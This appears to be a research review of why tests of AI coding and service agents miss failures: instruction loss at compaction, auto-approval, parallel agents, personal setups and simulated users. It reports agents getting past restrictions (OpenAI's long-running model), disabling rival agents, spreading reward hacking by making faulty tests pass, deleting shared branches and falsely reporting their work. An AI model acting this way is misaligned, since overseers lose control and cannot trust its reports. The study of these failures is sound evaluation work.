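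Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Wang and colleagues placed instructions in long histories and found that, on average, only 17% survived. They used mostly open models and built many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, which may have made the instructions easier to lose than in one continuous job. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction in 44 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat. Their estimate is the better guide to ordinary coding, although the sample is small and a language model judged which instructions had survived. With a second model as the judge, the figure was about 75%.

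Summaries omitted 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a project's purpose by rereading its files, but an instruction like "Don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that 53% of safety rules survived one round with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10% survived five, even though the model was told in the prompt to keep them. If each compaction in the Claude Code sessions removed the same share of the remaining instructions about how to work, about three-quarters of them would be gone after three compactions.

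Even a long test can miss these failures. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on three demanding benchmarks and varied how early compaction began. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to the scores. Yet on one benchmark, where agents had to rebuild a program without copying it or using the internet, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. The score measured whether the finished program worked. Testers who run longer sessions therefore also have to check whether the agent still follows instructions that don't affect the final product.

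The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so the omissions don't explain it. Salle and colleagues didn't measure whether the lost instructions in the Claude Code sessions led to any harm.

Testers can sometimes avoid waiting for a session to grow by lowering the limit at which compaction begins, as Salle and colleagues did, or by starting from a saved history that is already long. But a very small history may make the test too easy. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, about 90% of instructions survived with a history of 10,000 tokens, and far fewer did with 100,000. The length of the summary also matters. When Chen cut the maximum from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%.

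Developers can also remove much of the problem without finding skilled testers. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect the user's instructions in a separate list, which they attached to each summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived, and the agent's choices followed them 93–96% of the time. Chen restored the original rules after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and saw no violations in his main tests.

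### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI tested a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods and found failures that its existing tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes these failures. The same model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company.

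During that use the model sometimes acted outside the limits set for it to reach the user's goal. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it took an hour to get past a restriction where earlier models had given up, so a half-hour test would have recorded good behaviour.

OpenAI also found that checking one action at a time was not enough. A series of steps could each look acceptable and still lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and made four changes:

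- It built new tests from the incidents, since its existing ones had not captured this behaviour.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models were worse at this in long runs. The trained model stayed within its instructions for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the agent had done.

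OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. When it published the account several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is good evidence that real use can reveal what a set of tests has missed, because OpenAI would have preferred its tests to have worked. It is weaker evidence that the new tests are sufficient, because tests built from incidents cover failures that have already happened, and the replays covered situations OpenAI already knew about. The company reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it doesn't give failure rates, the number of users or the hours of work, so outsiders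 can't judge how rare a remaining failure would have to be to go unnoticed. The first version of the monitor interrupted users more than necessary, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

OpenAI's account fits both patterns of failure over time. A persistent model takes more steps, so it has more chances to do something wrong even if the risk at each step stays the same. It also remembers instructions less well in long runs, which suggests that the risk at each step rises. OpenAI doesn't separate the two patterns, but it does say that a test should reflect how long sessions last in real use, which would help with either.

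### Skill and duration

A long session alone is enough to cause many of these failures. The agents in Chen's and Wang's experiments lost instructions while following scripts, with no skilled user involved. A beginner who keeps everything in one long chat could run into the same problem, and so could anyone with a large inbox.

Skilled users may still meet such failures far more often because more of their sessions are long. Suppose 10% of skilled users' sessions reach compaction, compared with 0.1% of other users' sessions, and 30% of the sessions that reach it then fail, whoever the user is. Skilled users' sessions would fail this way 100 times as often (3% against 0.03%). A developer who tested 100 sessions from skilled users would see about three failures, while testing 100 sessions that reach compaction, from any users, would produce about 30.

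Skill probably matters more directly through the instructions people give. Anthropic's expertise ratings depended partly on how precisely users directed the agent and what they asked it to verify, and Salle and colleagues found that instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear. A novice who asks only for a working website may lose nothing important at compaction, while an expert who also specifies which files to leave alone and which checks to run has more to lose. The expert may also have stopped watching because the agent followed those rules for the first two hours.

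Skilled users can also protect themselves by repeating important rules, starting a new session before the old one fills up, or putting the rules somewhere that compaction doesn't affect. When Chen placed a rule in the system message, the standing instructions that some products preserve in full, compaction caused no additional violations. When the same rule was in an ordinary user message, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Emphatic wording helps less. Wang and colleagues compared phrasings on open models, and the best combination of model and phrasing preserved only 38% of instructions.

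None of these experiments gave novices and experts the same long job, so they can't show whether experts' precautions outweigh their greater exposure. Yue's case is a reason not to assume they do. She worked on AI alignment, gave a clear instruction and tried the agent for weeks before using it on her real email. But she didn't know when this particular product would compact its history or what would survive, and an expert in AI may lack that kind of tool fluency.

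## Failures from automatic approval, parallel agents and personal setups

Short sessions can also fail in ways that ordinary tests miss. Skilled users are more likely to let an agent act without approval, run several agents at once, and build up their own instructions and plug-ins. Each habit lets the system enter states that a tester with one agent, manual approval and standard settings never creates.

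### Automatic approval

When an agent has to ask before each action, the user can stop a mistake before it takes effect. Suppose someone asks an agent to clean up old branches, the separate lines of work in a software project, and it prepares a command that would delete branches on the team's shared server. A user who reviews the command can refuse it, but with automatic approval the agent deletes the branches and carries on working in the project without them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case like this. A tester who refuses the command never sees what the agent would have done after the deletion.

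Permission prompts are only useful if people pay attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so someone who read every prompt might also approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they examine some proposals closely. However, plans may also deserve rejection more often than single commands.

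Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

At the average approval rate, 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would run even with prompts, so removing the prompts would increase the number by about 16%. After 50 prompts, the increase would be only about 5%. Manual approval therefore seems weakest late in a long session, when earlier mistakes have had the most time to build up. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change. But if real users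 refused three times as often, 59% of the dangerous commands would still run.

About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking for permission to run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

People who skip approval prompts may still check the results. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected about as often when the agent had written nearly all of the code as when it had written less. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. However, code changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for changes written by people. An automatic scanner counted the flaws, and the two groups of changes may have involved different kinds of work. Still, users' frequent objections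 didn't remove all of the flaws.

Checking afterwards works well when a mistake is easy to undo. In 90.5% of the failure episodes that Tang and colleagues identified, the developer lost only effort and trust. Just 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents finalised a release without confirmation or deleted unsaved work. The number is low partly because developers stepped in early, so it doesn't show how often agents would cause such damage unsupervised.

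On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check approves or blocks each action instead of the user. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Experienced users had been about twice as likely as newcomers to use full automatic approval, but most newcomers now start with a form of automatic approval.

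A failure that requires automatic approval can therefore stop being expert-only without any change to the model or the faulty code. Failures that require manual approval may become expert-only, because the people who deliberately chose that setting keep it, and they probably know the product better than average. Manual approval could then become an unusual setup that testers neglect.

When auto mode's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Testers who approve every action by hand or turn off all checks would not see how the agent behaves after a block.

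### Two agents and one file

For example, a shop's information file might have two lines, "Delivery: 5 days" and "Returns: 14 days". The owner asks agent A to change delivery to 3 days and agent B to change returns to 30 days. Each agent reads the whole file, edits its own copy and writes the whole copy back.

| Step | What happens | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the file | 5 days | 14 days |
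| 2 | B reads the file | 5 days | 14 days |
| 3 | A writes its copy | 3 days | 14 days |
| 4 | B writes its copy | 5 days | 30 days |

A's change has disappeared, although both agents did what the owner asked and A could honestly report success. As with the Therac-25, the result depends on timing. If each agent reads before it writes, the two reads and two writes can happen in six orders, and four of them lose one of the edits. The other two are safe because one agent finishes before the other starts, and a tester who runs one agent at a time sees only those two.

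Suppose each agent reads the file once an hour at a random moment and writes its edit two minutes later. A single agent never loses an edit this way. With two agents, the chance of losing at least one edit in the hour is about 7%, and with five it is about 51%. Running several agents can therefore often cause a failure that one agent could not, even if each agent works as it would alone.

Claude Code has a feature that lets several agents work as a team. Anthropic's guide to it, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, warns that two agents editing the same file will overwrite each other's changes, and recommends giving each agent different files. The feature is experimental and off by default, so testers who keep the standard settings won't encounter its problems.

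### Changes that work only separately

Developers can prevent most simple overwrites by giving each agent its own copy of the project. Software then merges the copies and reports a conflict if two agents changed the same lines. But a merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program. In one example from *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, the merge reported no conflicts, but one agent's new functions were missing because the other had rewritten the part of the program that contained them.

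Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, explain how two correct changes can fail together. One agent speeds up a price service by caching recently used prices, and makes the existing update function clear the cache. Meanwhile, another agent adds a bulk update that writes prices directly to the database. If the bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service may still return 100 because nothing has cleared the cache. Each change passes its tests alone, and the two merge without conflict.

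How often this happens in practice is unclear. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of changes that developers had already reviewed and merged into Django, a toolkit for building websites, and had agents redo both changes in each pair. Combining the agents' versions caused a new failure in only one of 834 runs. In tasks built to include a breaking change, the combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. The Django failure rate is probably too low, because development and review may have made the changes compatible, and the rate on the constructed tasks is too high by design. A better estimate would require records of parallel agents' work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

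*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent that received two related tasks with two agents that each received one and didn't know about the other. When the tasks required incompatible edits to the same code, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent completed both in 62% of cases, and two agents did so in 16%. When the tasks only had to share an interface, the figures were 86% and 57%. The gap comes mainly from poor coordination, because the same model could often do both tasks when it had all the information.

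Telling an agent that another existed made no significant difference, and letting the two exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually discussed the right subjects, but sometimes read messages too late or agreed on a design and didn't follow it. In the scripted scenarios of *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a tool's warnings about conflicts also came too late to help when agents worked simultaneously, because the agents had already made the edit. When n agents rewrote one file, there were n − 1 conflicts. A planner that prevented such overlaps eliminated the conflicts.

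Agents can also waste effort by duplicating each other's work. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that 78% of the work in one comparison repeated a teammate's task, and that the share fell to zero when the agents used a shared system for claiming tasks. Sarkar developed that system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Agents that behave alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branches the same name. In another, agents with no other way to coordinate repeatedly submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Many agents checking a queue too often can make it unusable, even if one agent doing so would be only a minor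 nuisance.

This similarity also makes the detection formula less reliable. If 30 agents face the same situation and tend to make the same mistake, they provide much less information than 30 independent tests. A developer may find no failures in a large group of agents because they all encountered the same version of the problem.

Conflicting instructions can cause worse trouble. In an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. No instruction was unusual by itself, but the agents soon treated one another as obstacles, and some disabled the others' accounts or repeatedly shut down their programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

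Users can encounter the failures of parallel agents without running several themselves, since three colleagues with one agent each could cause the same problems. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on 33,596 code changes proposed by agents. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's proposal, although many overlapping proposals don't conflict. Few individual users run several agents, but a beginner on a busy project may face more concurrency problems than an expert working alone.

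### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass instead of submitting correct code that failed it or reporting the fault.

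In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Being in a team was not the cause, since only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

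Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw one in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because some problems may have encouraged cheating more than others. A later experiment avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats appeared in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
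|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread, though this was the only Anthropic model in the experiments.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. These agents may have copied the method from the rejected code despite its label. Warnings worked better. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

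Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. One agent in each network cheated by design, and no label showed whether the system had accepted its work. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

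Cheating could carry over from one problem to the next within a conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new session with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

A tester who runs agents one at a time could easily underestimate this problem. If each agent has an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of five will cheat, and the others can copy the cheat from a shared record. Real teams may have a much lower risk. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem contained a test that no honest program could pass. The experiments show that cheating can spread, but they don't measure how often it does in ordinary work.

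### Personal setups and their combinations

A skilled user's setup may include instruction files that the agent reads at the start of each session, memory from earlier conversations, saved skills, and plug-ins that connect it to other software. One setting can change what another does. For instance, when a Claude Code agent starts a team, its teammates inherit its permission mode, so if the user has turned off all permission prompts for the first agent, the whole team works without them.

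Anthropic's guide describes two other effects that a user might not expect. Teammates load the project's instruction file, skills and plug-ins but not the first agent's conversation, so a rule that the user gave only there won't reach them unless the first agent passes it on. The product also approves teammates' plans automatically, although users reject 39% of the plans they see themselves. Teammates' edits and commands still follow the usual permission settings, but if prompts are turned off, the user approves neither the plans nor the edits and commands.

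Twenty settings that can each be on or off have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take about two years.

Ordinary software rarely needs such thorough testing. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined reported faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, one or two conditions, such as a setting or an input value, were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of the faults. No fault required more than six conditions.

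Testers can take advantage of this with pairwise testing, which covers every combination of values for every pair of settings. Three settings have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Memory | Plug-in | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations: both off, both on, and each one on alone. Eight well-chosen tests can do the same for twenty settings. But no test in the table has all three features on, so these tests would miss a failure that requires all three, and an enthusiastic user is quite likely to have that setup.

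The method should still find many ordinary programming faults in AI products, such as two plug-ins that use the same name for different commands. It is less clear how well it works for the model's own behaviour, because a language model may fail only sometimes under the same conditions, while a conventional program usually fails every time. If two settings together cause a failure in 1 of 20 sessions, a tester needs 59 sessions with both to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating each of the eight tests 59 times would take 472 sessions, still far fewer than a million.

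Some failures may also depend on the total amount of text rather than on any particular pair of settings. Suppose each of twenty features adds 5,000 tokens to the context window and the product starts to lose instructions at 90,000 tokens. The failure appears only when at least 18 features are on, but a pairwise test typically turns on about half. One extra test with all twenty on would catch this failure.

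Instruction files and memories are harder to cover because their contents matter, and two users who both have memory turned on can have completely different information about them passed to the model. Xia and colleagues raise a similar concern that three or more parallel code changes may fail together even though every pair works. Nobody seems to have repeated Kuhn's count for language models, so pairwise testing is a sensible starting point but not a guarantee.

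### Memory and personalisation

The same question can produce different answers for different users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users enter identical questions in their own accounts. The researchers also sent the questions to the same models through an API, with no account or history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API answers but 35% of the answers from users' accounts. They named Patagonia in 91% and 37% of them, respectively.

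Different recommendations may be exactly what users want, but answers to factual questions varied too. On one medical question, the accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the standard tests. The researchers deliberately selected questions with some variation, so the result doesn't show how often personalisation makes an answer wrong.

Memory may not explain the entire difference, because the chat products also give models standing instructions and tools that the programming interface lacks. To reduce this problem, the researchers added samples of chat history to questions from a standard knowledge test. On 23% of the 514 questions, GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that it hadn't given in ten runs without a history. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on 25%, and it scored lower with each of the ten simulated histories than in any run without one. Both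 models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the experiment is a reason for testers to include accounts with a history.

### What real coding sessions show

Personal setups are common among the early adopters in SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent used a saved skill in 28% of Claude Code sessions and handed part of its work to a helper agent in 48%. Users often objected, but a language model still scored 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success.

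In the larger collection, Tang and colleagues found that when developers objected to something in one session, the chance of an objection in the next session on the same project was 52%, compared with 34% otherwise. Some developers may complain more than others, but the pattern also fits problems that persist in a project or its setup.

The most persistent errors were in operating the computer, such as using the wrong file path or a command that the user's system doesn't accept. Tang and colleagues compared consecutive sessions that both contained a failure and found that such an error was 4.1 times as likely to appear in the second session if it had appeared in the first. The ratio for faulty code was 1.6. A test that tries many setups once each may record an operating error as an isolated case, while the person with that setup encounters it repeatedly.

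Between February 2025 and April 2026, failure episodes per user message fell, but broken instructions and agents' false reports about their own work made up a growing share of them. The share of broken instructions can rise even as they become less common, if faulty code declines faster. Developers who mainly test whether code works may therefore be measuring the failures that are declining fastest.

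Broken instructions made up a larger share of failure episodes in terminal sessions (49%) than in code editors (32%), but terminals had fewer episodes overall, about 5 per 100 user messages compared with 13. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 2.5 broken instructions that users objected to per 100 messages in terminals and 4.3 in editors, although each terminal message may set off more work. The larger share in terminals therefore may not reflect a difference between expert and ordinary use.

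Damage was more likely to spread in terminal sessions than in editor sessions. Of the episodes that caused damage, 31% in terminals affected the wider project and 8% affected outside systems, compared with 13% and 2% in editors. Terminal agents more often publish software or operate online services, so the difference probably reflects both the tasks people give them and how well they do them.

The type of tool is a poor measure of skill, because an expert may prefer an editor and a beginner can follow instructions to install a terminal agent. About 80% of the terminal sessions used Claude Code, while the identified editor sessions mostly used Cursor, so the comparison is also largely between two products. Terminal sessions mostly came later in the period, when broken instructions made up a larger share of failures everywhere. Restricting the comparison to data from one source reduced the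 gap from 17 percentage points to about 12, but didn't separate the effects of product, task and user.

Using people's choice of tool to estimate their skill can also hide a real difference between experts and beginners. Suppose broken instructions make up 60% of experts' failures and 30% of beginners', and everyone has the same number of failures. If 60% of terminal users and 40% of editor users are experts, broken instructions would make up 48% of failures in terminals and 42% in editors. The 30-point difference between experts and beginners would appear as a 6-point difference between tools.

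## How well simulated users stand in for skilled people

Simulated users let a developer change only the user while keeping the product and task the same, which records of real sessions rarely allow. They express ordinary requests fairly well and help developers compare agents, but they usually cooperate more, know more and vary less than real people. Nobody appears to have checked whether they reproduce the habits that set skilled users apart, such as interrupting an agent or running several at once.

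### How a simulated user works

The basic design is easiest to see in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline:

1. A language model receives private instructions with a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. In many tests the instructions also give it a personality and rules about what to reveal and when.
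2. The simulated user writes to the agent, which can read the company's policies and use tools to look up or change records but can't see the instructions.
3. The two take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one a correct solution would produce, and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information.

Scoring can go wrong even if the simulated user is realistic. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports that τ-bench's scoring function leaves the correct solution in the database. A separate program that later scored the conversations read that solution instead of the agent's work, and recorded a success rate of 94.3% when the true rate was 65.5%.

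A developer can repeat a test with simulated users on every new model at little cost. Simulated users are especially attractive for finding expert-only failures, because every session can be skilled and as long as necessary. In the earlier example, where a failure occurs in 1 of 200 skilled sessions, 598 such sessions have a 95% chance of finding it. That figure holds only if simulated experts trigger the failure as often as real ones do. If they trigger it a tenth as often, the chance falls to about 26%. If they never do what causes the failure, running more sessions won't help.

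### Comparisons with people on customer service tasks

*Lost in Simulation*, from January 2026, compares simulated and human users on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. The participants lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and most groups had about 40 people. Each person did four tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with the American participants, close to the 50% average with simulated users that the researchers had set by their choice of tasks. But when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the two success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks, since an agent with a true success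 rate of 20% on a task would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the user. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could easily mistake that difference for progress in the agent.

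Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than human ones. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated ones and 24.5% of the human ones. People caused most of the failures in their own conversations, for example by misunderstanding something or following only some of the instructions. A developer who relies on simulated users may see many of the agent's mistakes but miss failures that begin with a confused customer.

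The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The error could also differ between skilled and unskilled users, but the researchers used participants' experience with AI only as a control when comparing other groups.

A larger study followed in March. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people on most tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, wrote quite differently from the participants:

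| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain in tone | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, while people left the agent to ask for them. The simulators rarely showed real frustration. The researchers call the result an "easy mode" for the agent. Their index of similarity to human users runs from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The index is only a rough measure of behaviour because parts of it rely on matching words.

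Better models did not reliably simulate users better. Four models trained specially to imitate people didn't close the gap either. A prompt written to correct the known differences made one simulator more lifelike in some respects but lowered its overall score on 50 tasks from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants in both studies were role-playing, with no real order to return or flight to catch. Real customers may be even less patient. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to coding or longer interactions, and that real users differ in expertise.

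### Too much knowledge

Simulated users may object to an AI's answers for different reasons than real people do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied 1,777 conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs in which the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user believed. For each conversation, Huang compared the user's real next message with one that GPT-6 Luna wrote from the same point.

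| Share of replies that pushed back | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| After the assistant disagreed | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| – and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| – and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| After the assistant agreed | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| – and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| – and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mostly reacted to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna, the simulated user, reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right and sometimes argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with part of a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna explained what was wrong with it.

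The difference is probably a little smaller than the table suggests. Luna often answered a disagreement by claiming the assistant had misread its request, and about half of those replies were really insisting. Language models also judged which replies counted as pushback and whether the assistant was right. Two larger Claude models came closer to real users in how much the assistant's disagreement affected them, but they objected far too often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50% of disagreements, compared with 21.4% for real users in the same conversations. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall objection rate closer to that of real users but didn't teach it when to object.

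Potts and Sudhof found that the least fluent users rarely react to failures. A simulated novice who checks every fact would notice many of them, so a test of skill that compares simulated novices with simulated experts could make novices and experts look far more alike than they are.

Telling a model to know less does not work reliably. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) describes simulators as having "superhuman" knowledge and struggling to keep to limits set in a prompt. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) used DeepSeek R1 to simulate non-experts who would sometimes answer that they didn't know or didn't care, because Claude and GPT-5 couldn't play the part. On 272 multiple-choice examples, R1 agreed with human annotators 67.7% of the time, not far below the 72.2% agreement among the annotators. A developer who finds a suitable model can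 therefore simulate a non-expert tolerably well in a narrow task.

Users also learn as they go. *KnowSim* (2026) keeps a record of what its simulated user knows and updates it with what the assistant explains, which is more realistic than a fixed label such as "novice". But the record covers knowledge of the subject, and someone can learn a lot about a subject without getting better at operating an agent.

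### Debugging for the agent and approving its mistakes

Knowledgeable simulated users can also do part of the agent's work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators with 348 real users, who had worked with agents in 351 sessions on things like web apps, games and designs. One real user, who wanted a program that draws an aiming mark over a video game, complained that the mark's colour wasn't updating. The simulated version of this user named the faulty line of code and told the agent how to fix it. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the simulator, messages containing code were 3.46 times as common as among real users.

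Yet simulated users also approved plainly unfinished work. In another session, the real user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent produced the image files, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Both habits can hide failures. If the simulated user repairs the code, the agent is never tested on that repair. If the simulated user accepts a missing file, the failure goes unreported. A real expert might also repair the code, but would be unlikely to accept the missing file.

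Existing checks don't reliably catch faults in simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave simulated users ten faults, such as changing the goal, stopping early, favouring one agent or approving broken work. Three earlier sets of checks each detected five or six of the ten, and the combined scores from these checks even favoured simulated users who accepted broken work. The researchers' own new set detected all ten, but they also designed the faults, so it may do less well on faults they didn't think of.

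The most lifelike simulator ranked agents less accurately than another simulator did. The researchers ranked nine agents by how satisfied real users seemed, then did the same with simulated users. Of the 36 possible pairs of agents, the simulator that was best at ranking put about 30 in the same order as real users did. The simulator with the highest overall score, which came closest to real users' typical behaviour, put about 26 in the same order. A developer who only wants to know which agent is better may therefore choose a different simulator from a developer who wants to see how people will use an agent.

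Simulated users still don't represent long sessions well. In the set of longer projects the researchers used for the planted faults, a tenth of the real sessions had 65 or more user messages, but no simulated session had more than 30.

### Coding users built from recorded sessions

Real logs can give a simulated user more specific goals and habits than an invented persona can. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a separate simulated user for each of 109 coding tasks, based on what one developer had asked for in a recorded session. Nearly half the tasks came from SWE-chat. After each agent turn, the simulator receives a description of the original developer's goals and when they stepped in, a summary of what the agent just did, and its own earlier decisions. It stays silent unless there is a reason to ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to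 inspect something.

Four people then compared real and simulated users in 156 pairs of sessions and tried to pick the real user in each pair. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The simulated messages were therefore plausible, but an agent may still fail differently with simulated users than with real ones. The simulated users expressed only about 71–74% of what the original developers had asked for.

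In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a simulator's follow-up message included everything the real developer had asked for in about 60% of 171 cases, some of it in another 30%, and none of it in 11%. The comparison leaves out 39 cases in which the developer or the simulator had nothing substantial to add. Those cases matter too, because supervising an agent well includes knowing when to say nothing.

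Wu, Zhao and colleagues kept fewer than 1% of 11,260 sessions. They removed sessions in which the developer wrote most of the final code, and jobs whose main purpose depended on outside systems, such as deploying software. These filters make it possible to repeat and score the tasks, but they also remove work in which a mistake can spread beyond the project.

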